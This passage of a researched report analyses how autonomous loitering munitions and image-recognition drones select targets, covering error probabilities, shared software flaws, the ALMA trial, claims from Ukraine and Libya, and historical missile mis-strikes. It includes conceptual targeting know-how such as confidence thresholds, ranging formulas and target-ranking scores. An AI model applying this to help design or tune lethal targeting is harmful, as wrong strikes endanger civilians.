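The formulas assume that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, but a crew often has a rough position for it. Letting the weapon search far beyond that position makes the results much worse. Kish and colleagues tried a search that spread outwards from the estimated position to ten times the standard deviation of the error. With a fixed threshold, the best setting gave 61.5% right attacks and 38.5% wrong ones. When they limited wrong attacks to 20%, right attacks fell to 5.7%, because the threshold had to be very strict to prevent wrong attacks during a long search through ground where the target almost certainly was not. Performance improved substantially when the weapon stopped accepting targets beyond a certain distance.

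The calculation is also based on lookalikes being scattered independently, but lorries gather in depots and civilian radars at ports and airports. Clumping lowers the average risk but makes it vary more from place to place. Suppose half of all valleys hold twice the expected number of lookalikes and the other half hold none. The chance of a wrong attack is then 60% in the crowded valleys and zero in the empty ones, which averages 30% instead of 39%. That average is a poor guide for a crew that does not know which kind of valley it faces.

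Assuming a single pass is a further simplification, because a loitering munition circles and may fly over the same lorry ten times. If the weapon has an independent 2% chance of error on each pass, the chance that it attacks the lorry at some point rises to 18%. If the error comes from something permanent, such as the shape of the lorry, the chance stays at 2%. The true figure is probably between these two and will differ from sensor to sensor. Koopman's exponential law raises the same difficulty, since it describes continuous looking "under unchanging conditions" (quoted in Rice, 2022).

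The enemy can change r. Jacques includes the chance of a clear line of sight in r, and for an anti-radiation weapon r can also include the chance that the radar is transmitting. Suppose the hostile crew in the valley switches its radar on for only a third of the time. For a weapon that passes once, r falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The chance of a right attack falls to 19%. The chance of a wrong one rises from 39% to 55%, even though the weapon and the civilian objects are unchanged, because a weapon that misses the hostile radar keeps searching. Decoys would instead raise both d and p.

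Recognition can also get worse without any deliberate effort by the enemy. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how a model loses accuracy when conditions drift away from its training data, for instance as a long war alters the surroundings or armies change their uniforms. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues more broadly that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems behave outside their training conditions. A figure of 2% from a test range may therefore be 10% in the valley, and formulas that use the test figure will then give the wrong result.

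Planners still have to estimate d, the density of lookalikes. Kish and colleagues write that planners can get all the relevant numbers from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and equipment. This seems too optimistic. An order of battle may help with decoys and other military vehicles, but it does not include civilian vehicles such as milk lorries. Jacques is more careful and says any serious analysis should vary the density to see how much the answer changes. Rosario advises guessing high. If planners set the threshold for more lookalikes than the area really holds, it will be stricter than necessary, but the chance of a wrong attack will stay below their limit.

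### Ten weapons and one mistake

Suppose an army sends ten weapons of the same type into ten similar valleys, and each has a 39% chance of attacking the wrong object. All ten will do so in about one in 11,000 such operations if their errors are independent, but in 39% of operations if a single cause decides the outcome for all of them.

Both cases average about four wrong attacks per operation. If the errors are independent, the army can expect close to that number each time, with a better than 99% chance of at least one. If the errors wholly share a cause, 61% of operations have no wrong attacks and the rest have ten. A few operations in a row without a wrong attack would therefore be much less reassuring than they seemed.

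Neither extreme is realistic. Ten weapons with identical software share the same p, but in ten valleys they meet different lorries in a different order. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software contains a flaw, such as a bad entry in a signature library, that makes every weapon attack half the lookalikes it meets. In a valley with fifty lookalikes, a flawed weapon almost always attacks one before it finds the radar. Allowing for the 5% chance of a flaw, all ten weapons would attack the wrong object in about one operation in 29. The possible flaw adds only about three percentage points to the risk from any one weapon, but it makes the failure of all ten hundreds of times more likely.

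A software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical weapon. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, regards this as a key difference between machines and people, because people are idiosyncratic and thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This is right about software, but it somewhat overstates how independent people's errors are, since people also share training, maps and briefings. Ten operators may well make the same error if the same officer has told them that the valley is free of civilian traffic. Still, one of them might look at the screen and doubt the briefing, whereas ten copies of a program will not differ in that way.

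Different munitions' errors can be linked even when the software has no particular flaw, because some lookalikes are more convincing than others. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of lookalike, which the weapon attacks 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, in a mix that averages 10%. If one munition has mistaken an object for a target, that object is probably one of the more convincing ones, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%. If the first munition rejected the object, the chance falls to 9.5%.

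One safeguard is to require two munitions to identify the same object as a target before either attacks. Jacques simulated pairs that flew the same path in search of one target. Requiring agreement raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49% when false-target attacks were common, but lowered it from 72% to 70% when they were rare, because both munitions had to recognise the real target. But his calculation for the rule treats the two judgements as independent. In his other example, which has three kinds of lookalike, two munitions would wrongly agree on 1.45% of the objects they met, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. A shared software flaw could make the second munition's judgement nearly worthless. He suggests having munitions approach from different directions or along offset paths, so that the same view is less likely to mislead both.

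How far a common error spreads also depends on how many attacks can happen before someone notices. Scharre points out that a faulty Harpy can hit at most one wrong object, and that its crew can then stop launching more, though it may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with the same fault and many missiles could keep attacking until it ran out. In the model, it would make k wrong attacks per sweep on average, or one for every 100 km² of the valley. *Decision Factors for Cooperative Multiple Warhead UAV Target Classification and Attack* (Decker, 2004) extends the mathematics to such aircraft. An army that launches ten single-use Harpys one after another, and checks what each has hit, may lose only the first to a shared flaw. If it launches all ten together, it finds out about the flaw only after the tenth strike.

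## What changes when the weapon recognises targets by shape or image?

In the wooded valley example, the chance of attacking a lookalike was assumed, but in practice it depends heavily on the sensor. A Harpy can ignore farm lorries, but a weapon with a camera has to tell vehicles apart by appearance, so every lorry, tractor and bus in the valley is a possible lookalike. Armies accept this risk because a camera can find targets that emit no radar signal, such as tanks, command vehicles and radars that are switched off.

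Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data without a person's help. The American Tomahawk cruise missile used an early related technology, which the defence news site TWZ describes in *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*. The missile scanned the ground below and compared the view with stored images to help it navigate and find its target. Newer missiles such as Storm Shadow do this with infrared seekers and can pick out a chosen point on the target.

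These missiles look for one particular target, or a few alternatives, that people programmed in before launch. In TWZ's view, this is why they have escaped most of the moral scrutiny that autonomous weapons attract. Their task is also easier, because a bridge stays where it is and the stored image can include the river banks on either side. A weapon that must recognise any radar truck, anywhere in a valley and from any angle, needs something more general than a picture of one place.

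### From pixels to a position

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, is an unusually detailed public account of a modern system. The drone it describes carries a small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which runs a detector from the widely used YOLO family of image-recognition models. Engineers train this kind of detector on labelled pictures, and the training process adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The resulting target profile is spread across the model's parameters, with no written list of features such as a radar truck's mast or eight wheels. The people who approve the profile therefore cannot read it through as they could a list of radar frequencies.

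In flight, the detector processes about 30 pictures a second and reports a class, a box around the object, a confidence score and the time for each object it finds. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Engineers can check scores against the true answers on test pictures, but the result holds only for similar conditions and a similar mix of objects. In the earlier example, the valley held one radar truck and about fifty lorries, and the weapon accepted 90% of radar trucks and 2% of lorries. If it searched the whole valley, it would accept on average 0.9 radar trucks and one lorry, so more than half of the vehicles it accepted as radar trucks would be lorries.

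TWZ points out that two armies could buy the same drone and choose very different confidence thresholds. A country fighting for survival might accept weak matches to carry out more attacks, while one with less at stake might demand strong ones.

The drone also needs to know where the object is. A camera gives a direction but no distance, so Scaleout works out the distance from the object's size in the picture:

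distance = f × H / h

Here H is the object's real height, h is its height in the image in pixels, and f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels, a radar truck 3 m high that fills ten rows of pixels is 300 m away.

The program takes H from the class it has assigned, so a wrong label also produces a wrong position. If the object is really a lorry 4 m high, it is 400 m away, and the calculated position is 100 m short. When the drone has flown 200 m closer, the program will place the lorry 150 m ahead, which moves the calculated position 50 m further on. A designer could treat this apparent retreat as a warning of a wrong label, but Scaleout does not mention doing so. It does average the estimates from successive pictures, giving more weight to confident detections, which removes much of the random error. Averaging does little if the lorry looks like a radar truck from the north and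 the drone approaches from that direction, because the resemblance will recur in picture after picture.

### What an outline leaves out

A radar's signal is part of what makes the radar worth attacking, whereas a command vehicle's shape only suggests that the vehicle is a worthwhile target. An army attacks the vehicle because officers inside are directing a battle, but the camera detects only a box-shaped body and some aerials. Those features are proxies, or measurable things that usually accompany what the attacker cares about. Officers may move into a civilian van that matches no target profile, and a family may flee in an abandoned army truck that does match one.

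The outline of an armoured vehicle also stays the same when its crew decides to surrender. With the camera in the example, a white flag one metre high would be about three pixels tall at 300 m, and a person watching might miss it too. But a detector trained only to sort vehicles into types would not report the flag even in a perfectly sharp picture, because it has no class for surrender.

Developers can add further proxies, such as movement. TWZ suggests that software could separate moving vehicles from stationary ones to avoid wasting drones on wrecks. But movement does not reveal who is driving, and a drone restricted to moving vehicles would not attack a missile launcher that was parked and ready to fire.

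Training can also make a model rely on unintended proxies. If most of the training pictures of radar trucks show them in open fields and most pictures of lorries show them on roads, the model may identify radar trucks partly by the field around them. The developers might discover this only when the model mistakes a lorry parked in a field for a radar truck.

TWZ defends the machine on the grounds that people also make horrific errors and may be less reliable than well-trained software. That may be true of naming vehicle types, which people find tiring and software can practise endlessly. The argument is less persuasive for everything outside the list of types, because an operator who cannot tell two models of truck apart may still notice children climbing out of one.

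### Following, suggesting and choosing

Makers and reporters use phrases such as "AI targeting" for jobs that demand very different things of the software.

The simplest image-based task is following an object that an operator has picked. TWZ gives the example of the Switchblade, which can fly itself to a target that a person has designated. This is useful close to the ground, where the radio link often fails. The software only has to find the same patch of the picture in the next frame, which it can do without identifying the object. Good tracking is therefore almost no evidence that a weapon can tell a radar truck from a lorry.

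Software that suggests objects to an operator has to recognise them, but the operator still makes the decision. Vasyl Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian armed forces, *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes an enthusiastic description of such software, according to which the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, while a person may not see it at all.

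Choosing an object unaided is target-class autonomy, the only one of these jobs in which recognition alone decides what the weapon hits.

Advertising often blurs the difference. After a live-fire test in Florida in 2026, the American company Auterion was quoted as saying that "software now decides who brings mass to the fight". But according to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, one soldier assigned three targets and authorised the strikes, while the software flew the drones in formation, kept them out of each other's way and guided them to the targets. The software let one person direct more weapons, but that person still chose what to hit.

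A weapon can also change tasks without new hardware. Scaleout built its system from separate modules for detection, position, ranking, navigation and steering, so users can match the level of autonomy to the mission. The same detector can fill in a map for soldiers on the ground or pass a target directly to the steering module.

### LOCAAS and the laser search

The US Air Force tried to build a weapon that chose vehicles by shape long before small drones carried image-recognition models. In 1998 it began work with the US Army and Lockheed Martin on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a 45 kg munition with a small jet engine. An aircraft or missile would release it, and satellite and inertial navigation would guide it to the general area of its targets.

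There it would search for up to 30 minutes from a height of about 230 m. It carried a laser radar, which sweeps a beam over the ground and times the reflections to measure distances. It used the distances to build a three-dimensional shape of each object and compared that shape with stored ones. If several objects matched, it would attack the one with the highest priority and choose the best warhead setting for that target.

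A laser radar measures distance directly, which avoids the problem with Scaleout's formula, in which a large object far away can pass for a smaller one nearby. It also won't misidentify a painted outline as a vehicle, though it can still misidentify a full-size dummy as one. Measuring a tank's shape with a laser gives no better evidence of who is inside.

According to published figures, LOCAAS had a search area of 86 km², almost as large as the invented valley, and could fly 185 km in half an hour at 370 km/h. To cover the area once in that time, it had to sweep a strip a little under half a kilometre wide and classify everything in it as it passed.

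The planned price was about $30,000 each for 12,000 munitions. The programme cost roughly $150 million before the United States cancelled it.

### The Swedish trial of January 2026

A much smaller aircraft later did something similar in Sweden. Amir (2026) reported the trial for TechRadar in September, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. InternetUA's Ukrainian retelling, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), describes how a BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running Scaleout's software, flew over a snow-covered test range and detected several objects. The drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives on it.

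People had drawn the map the drone relied on and set the limits of the mission, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a working radio link stood by throughout but did not intervene. Since the drone would attack unless the pilot stopped it, this was target-class autonomy under supervision.

The live link was a sensible precaution, but it limits what the trial can show. InternetUA concludes that a small drone can detect, rank and select targets without a data link. That is a fair conclusion about the software if it never used the link. However, a pilot in the trial could have stopped the drone if they saw it turning towards the wrong vehicle, which may not be possible in a war with heavy jamming.

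The ranking deserves as much attention as the recognition. Scaleout describes a weighted formula that takes account of an object's class, how often the drone has seen it and how confident the detector is. It does not publish the weights. Suppose the score were simply the value of the class multiplied by the confidence, with values that people set before launch:

| Object on the ground | Label from the software | Value of the class | Confidence | Score |
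|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian lorry | Radar truck | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Engineering vehicle | Engineering vehicle | 5 | 0.85 | 4.25 |
| Command vehicle | Command vehicle | 8 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

The drone would attack the lorry, because a doubtful match to a valuable class outranks a good match to an ordinary one. Raising the value of radars therefore increases the danger to anything that vaguely resembles one. A minimum confidence of 0.6 would prevent this mistake, but it would also spare the command vehicle. People would have to choose the values and the minimum together, and a crew that raised the value of radars during a campaign might not realise that it had made the weapon more likely to attack the wrong target.

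Scaleout's drone can also switch targets during the approach if a higher-scoring object comes into view. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the attack once it detects the target again with enough confidence. A Harpy, by contrast, homes in on the radar's signal throughout its dive and breaks off if the signal stops. A detector that recognises classes may not be able to tell one vehicle from another of the same type, so Scaleout's drone could resume its attack on a different vehicle. The last known position helps to distinguish them, provided that the first vehicle has not driven away.

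Accounts of the trial differ. Scaleout, writing in February, named a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different target types (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle). It may have been describing another flight. It also placed the trial in the "Swedish arctic", although the test site at Karlskoga is about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems' press release about the three-day event did not mention a strike.

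Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that NATO's DIANA programme, which supports start-ups with military uses, selected Scaleout as one of its innovators for 2025. "NATO-backed" therefore refers to support for the company, and does not imply that NATO approves of a drone that picks its own targets.

### What has anyone measured?

Scaleout has published some measurements from its winter trial, which took place at −18 °C in heavy fog over snow-covered ground. The calculated position of the target settled within 1 to 2 m of the true one. The software took about 30 milliseconds to process an image, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s moves 60 cm.

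These are respectable figures for reaching an object, but they do not measure how often the detector missed a target vehicle or how often it labelled something else as a target, the two rates used in the search model. Scaleout acknowledges that the fog "challenged our object detection models" but does not say by how much.

A widely quoted figure from Ukraine has the same limitation. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote in 2025 that drones with AI guidance often needed only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine (Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, 2025). If each drone is an independent attempt, the chance of success per drone rises from about 12% to about 67%. But a drone can achieve this gain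 without recognising anything, by flying the last stretch by itself towards a vehicle that its operator has picked.

The strike in Sweden adds little to this. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of only 5%. And neither Scaleout nor InternetUA mentions any civilian vehicles on the range, so there may have been no wrong targets to hit.

A convincing test would need many lookalikes. If a weapon attacks each one with probability p, it ignores n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2%, this falls below 5% at about 150 lookalikes, so a maker whose weapon ignores 150 in a row can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. To keep wrong attacks in the valley down to 1%, the rate had to be about one in 2,700. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 8,100 lookalikes without a mistake. They would also have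 to be different vehicles in different weather, because repeated passes over the same lorry add little new evidence.

Testing against 8,100 real lorries is impractical, so developers use simulation. TWZ expects them to run thousands or even millions of virtual trials, "under every circumstance imaginable". Scaleout has partnered with another company, AI Verse, to use computer-generated pictures for training. Simulation is a reasonable way to find many errors cheaply, but it cannot find errors that depend on something nobody thought to simulate. If the same program generates both the training and test pictures, the tests will not reveal what it leaves out.

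Any measured rate may also go out of date quickly. Scaleout says a fixed model will perform worse in new surroundings or against new camouflage or targets, and sells a system for updating it. Each unit's ground station trains the model on what its own drones have encountered. The system then combines the changes and distributes the new version automatically. If one battalion encounters a new kind of camouflage, the drones of all the others can be updated to recognise it. But a wrong label for a common lorry could also reach every drone at once. Strictly speaking, each new version is a different recogniser, so the old test results no longer describe it.

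### Who picks the target in Ukraine?

Armed forces are adopting this technology fastest in the war in Ukraine, where claims about it are also hardest to check. Little of it was visible in 2023. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which accompanied their catalogue of 24 weapons, Bode and Watts (2023) found that makers advertised most of the weapons as needing an operator's approval to strike. They found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, which is better known for a disputed report from Libya. These references do not establish what the software does, and much of the material came from the makers.

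By March 2025 Ukrainian companies were selling recognition software separately from the drones. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, it could be added to various platforms to handle navigation, target recognition and the last stretch of an attack. Bondar nevertheless insisted in GZERO's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine.

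Bondar took a different view of a Russian attack in 2026, which she called the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting causing civilian deaths. On 6 July a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarise the findings of a New York Times investigation into the attack.

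The evidence is more direct than usual because the drone's computer was unencrypted. Investigators found terrain images for navigation and code listing the classes of object the drone was to recognise and attack. Other wrecks with the same type of computer had no antennas for remote control. Ukrainian air-defence officials said about half a dozen drones had flown together without emitting any radio signals.

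Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and specialists, who have an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, but it could not confirm what the software had done. The Jetson Orin is a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and belongs to the same family as the one in Scaleout's drone.

Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the machine made a narrower choice than headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) suggest. People sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks then selected the point to hit. This is much closer to a missile choosing its aim point than to a Harpy searching a valley. The drone never reached that point because it failed to clear an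 apartment building on the way and hit a wall. The deaths are therefore evidence of a flying failure and provide little evidence of how well the software recognised propane tanks.

The choice of class is more troubling, because propane tanks stand behind restaurants and farmhouses as well as at petrol stations, and a tank that supplies an army looks the same as one that heats a school. In this attack, people had limited the danger by naming one site, though that site was itself a doubtful target. A drone searching a whole city with the same profile could recognise every tank correctly and still hit mostly civilian ones.

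Later reports differ on how far the technology has come. In September 2026 the Ukrainian agency UNN wrote in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* that AI was helping drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator. In October Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both sides were using AI-powered drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, but this was a wartime leader's forecast and did not describe any weapon.

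On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Others can only navigate without satellites, which is a much smaller step, and the report of the Kyiv attack does not establish which ability those drones used. She also reports analysts' warning that Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. That purpose would explain the daytime flights, since clear pictures of Ukrainian targets require daylight.

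## Which wrong strikes by searching weapons are documented?

The best-documented cases of a weapon picking the wrong object involve missiles, not loitering munitions. An anti-ship missile, for instance, flies to where its target should be and then searches for it with its own radar. People have usually chosen one particular ship, and the search lasts only moments. But as with the munition circling over the wooded valley, several objects may match during the search, and nobody is there to identify the right one.

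A strike can be wrong in different ways. Suppose the crew in the valley needs to destroy one particular air-defence radar. The munition may hit another hostile radar, which is the wrong member of the class. It may hit a lookalike, such as a weather radar. It may stray and come down outside the search area without selecting a target there. Or it may hit what the crew described after the situation has changed, for instance because friendly troops captured the radar an hour earlier. These types can overlap, and a stray or a strike on outdated information may not involve a recognition error.

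Four missile strikes between 1982 and 2003 cover most of this range.

| Strike | What people chose | What the weapon hit | Who gave the account | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Atlantic, 1982 (two Exocets) | A large British ship, probably the carrier Hermes | The container ship Atlantic Conveyor; 12 died | A British inquiry and a former officer of the ship | Wrong member of the class |
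| Off Hawaii, 1988 (one Harpoon) | An old hulk used as a target | The Indian freighter Jag Vivek; 1 died | The US Navy and the ship's captain, who disagreed | Lookalike, in an area that the Navy treated as clear |
| Sofia, 1999 (one HARM) | A Yugoslav radar near the border | An empty house in Bulgaria | NATO, with outside analysts | Probably a stray |
| Near Najaf, Iraq, 2003 (one HARM) | A radar that had locked on to the aircraft | That radar, which was American | US Central Command | Possibly a pilot's mistake about whose radar it was |

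### Anti-ship missiles: Atlantic Conveyor and Jag Vivek

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine naval pilots took off to attack the British aircraft carriers. Analysts had estimated the carriers' position by tracking British jets on radar as they flew back to their ships. Near that position, the pilots climbed twice to use their own radars, and on the second climb they found two large ships behind a smaller one. They selected the largest, released two Exocets (French-built anti-ship missiles) and turned away. The missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores for the British landing. Twelve people aboard died, and the fire destroyed the ship and almost everything on it.

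Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, reconstructs the attack from the Board of Inquiry's report, ships' logs and correspondence with witnesses. The missiles flew at about ten miles a minute and would have switched on their seekers about five miles from the target's expected position, leaving about half a minute to search. A frigate on their path, Ambuscade, had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that produces a false radar echo. The missiles probably locked on to the chaff briefly, flew through it and had to search again.

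Two large ships were then ahead of them. Hermes had turned its bow towards them, which made its echo smaller, and was trailing its own chaff. Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff launchers and was side-on to them. A lookout on Hermes watched a missile come towards the carrier until "suddenly it bore to the right".

If Brooks is correct, the pilots targeted Hermes, but the missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor instead. The container ship still belonged to the target class because it was an enemy vessel carrying military equipment, and the commander of the British land forces considered its destruction the most serious loss of the war. The loss of Hermes, however, might have ended the British campaign.

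People on the British side also affected which ship was hit. The agreed plan was for Atlantic Conveyor to turn its stern to any approaching missile, but an order from Hermes put it on a course that exposed its side. Brooks suspects the message was garbled, because the order was to turn *to* 040 degrees, while a turn *of* 40 degrees to port would have pointed the stern at the missiles. The arithmetic fits, but this is a guess. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, gave a different account, in which the pilots had probably fired at the frigate Ambuscade. In both accounts, the missiles passed through Ambuscade's chaff, searched again and found Atlantic Conveyor.

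The search model also doesn't account for what happened with the chaff, because it assumes that a weapon destroys itself when it attacks a decoy. These missiles flew through the chaff and resumed the search, so a decoy that protected one ship endangered another.

A Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile, made a similar switch during a peacetime exercise off Hawaii on 12 December 1988. A Navy jet fired the missile, which carried a dummy warhead, at a target hulk. It hit the superstructure of the Jag Vivek, a freighter bound for Singapore, and killed a crewman. The Navy said the guidance system had locked on to the freighter instead of the hulk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The pilot had launched from beyond visual range of both ships.

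The Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about why the freighter was there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy said the ship had entered restricted waters and "diverted" the missile. The captain said the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was out of the danger area. A Navy spokesman found it "difficult to believe" that nobody had done the usual survey of the area before firing. All these statements date from the first two days after the impact, before any inquiry could have tested them. The paper's two reports also give different lengths for the ship, 550 feet in one and 250 feet in the other.

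The missiles found their targets in almost the same way in the strikes off the Falklands and off Hawaii. In each, a seeker searched near the expected position and locked onto a ship that nobody had aimed at. One ship counts as the wrong member of a class and the other as a lookalike only because of their ownership and cargo, which a radar echo does not reveal.

The freighter contributed to the strike only by being within the seeker's reach, though the Navy's word "diverted" makes it sound like the cause. The exercise was safe only if the target was the sole ship within that reach, and people had to confirm this before launch. A Harpoon takes just under six minutes to fly its nominal range of 65 miles. If the captain was right, the advice he had received was already more than half an hour old when the pilot fired.

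### Anti-radiation missiles: Sofia and Najaf

Late on 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a NATO aircraft detected that an air-defence system had locked on to it. The pilot fired a HARM at an active Yugoslav radar near the Bulgarian border. The missile came down in a suburb of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, and wrecked an empty house three miles from the city centre, CBS News reported.

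NATO's spokesman said that the missile had strayed, and apologised. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* suggested that the Yugoslav crew had switched off the radar, perhaps after deliberately provoking the shot, and that the missile had flown on without a signal until it reached the end of its range. If so, it did not select a target in Sofia. The early accounts do not rule out that it had picked up another transmitter near the city, although nobody quoted in them suggested this. Bulgarian air force officials correctly identified the weapon as a HARM but wrongly called it laser-guided, so first reports of this kind need some caution.

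Other missiles also landed in the wrong country. In June 1999 a British minister told Parliament that six had fallen on Bulgaria since the conflict began (Hansard, 1999). NATO had admitted that five were its own, and the sixth was believed to be Yugoslav. None had injured anyone. The minister's answer does not distinguish anti-radiation missiles from other kinds.

A Harpy is supposed to break off and resume circling when the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, which should prevent a stray like this one. But it then remains armed in the air and keeps searching for a match, perhaps for hours.

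The strike near Najaf is the weakest of the four as evidence about machines, because the missile went where the pilot sent it. On 24 March 2003, an American F-16 pilot in Iraq fired a HARM at a radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The radar belonged to a US Patriot air-defence battery. The missile damaged the radar, and US Central Command reported no American casualties, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

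Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one, but had done "the right thing" in any case. A Patriot battery had shot down a British jet the day before, so the pilot might have identified the radar correctly and fired anyway.

A machine might even have done better than the pilot, who had a warning that something had locked on and very little time to identify it. A Harpy with a library of only Iraqi signals could well have ignored the Patriot. That advantage would disappear if the enemy used the same type of radar.

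### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about a loitering munition selecting its own targets comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described fighting a year earlier in which forces allied to the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition, a 7 kg quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

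The panel described attacks on enemy troops and their convoys, which the weapons' users wanted to hit. News reports presented this as the first autonomous attack on people by such a weapon, but even if it was, it would not have been a wrong strike. Nothing in the passage suggests that a Kargu-2 mistook civilians or their vehicles for military targets.

It is also uncertain whether the weapon chose any target. The passage does not identify a particular strike. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary drone hit the convoys, and "remotely engaged" would be an odd description of an attack that no person controlled. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the panel had revealed that autonomous weapons "have been used in Libya". The group quoted the panel's sentence but replaced the ordinary drones and the "or" with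 an ellipsis, so its readers could not see that the panel had named two kinds of weapon.

Bode and Watts add that the panel does not explicitly say that the Kargu-2 killed anyone or was in an autonomous mode at the time. The panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but that sentence is about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so the phrase may refer to launchers as much as to people.

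The missing data link does not show that the munition chose its own target. An operator can pick out a truck on video and leave the munition to follow it after jamming has cut the link. An operator can also send the munition to a position and lose contact on the way. STM, the maker, advertised something close to this in a 2018 video, with a "fire-and-forget" function that worked by "entry of the target coordinates". Or the operator can tell the munition to attack any truck it finds, which would be target-class autonomy. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a search of that kind, but it seems to describe what the weapon could do rather than what it did.

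The panel was not well placed to settle the question. Its footnote for this part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published studies, its own analysis and social media commentary. Turkey had not fully answered the panel's questions about arms trafficking and supply chains. The panel's task was to monitor an arms embargo, which Turkey would have broken by sending the weapon to Libya whether or not anyone steered it.

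STM denied the claim, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". But the company had earlier advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and its 2018 video showed the weapon apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck and then striking it. After the UN report, STM dropped the word "autonomous" and wrote that an operator carried out every strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording without changing the equipment.

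This makes the denial poor evidence of what a Kargu-2 could do in 2020. The old advertising is also poor evidence of what one did. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their drones' independence when selling them and to play it down when accused of selling killer robots.

STM has since brought the word back and now calls a Kargu with a seeker for radio signals "fully autonomous". At a 2025 arms fair, STM (2025) showed a video in which six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of people, then three dive at each. The company describes the split as automatic. However, drones can divide targets among themselves after a person has approved them, so the video doesn't show whether a person approved the targets, which is also the unresolved question in Libya.

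### Nagorno-Karabakh, Pakistan and Ukraine

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a much larger scale in its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Bode and Watts cite estimates that it had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all of Israeli design. Azerbaijani forces seem to have used them first against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war. Loitering munitions and other drones probably killed some of them, but nobody has published a count by weapon.

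Analysts could identify destroyed tanks, radars and trucks from photographs and video, but not the type of munition that had hit each one. It was even harder to establish who had chosen the target. An operator reportedly inspects the SkyStriker's target on video and can call off the attack until two seconds before impact. According to early press coverage, the Orbiter 1K scans an area, detects a target and destroys it independently, but according to another account, an operator watches its video throughout the mission. Bode and Watts conclude that all three types might be technically able to attack without human assessment, but that their users seem to include it.

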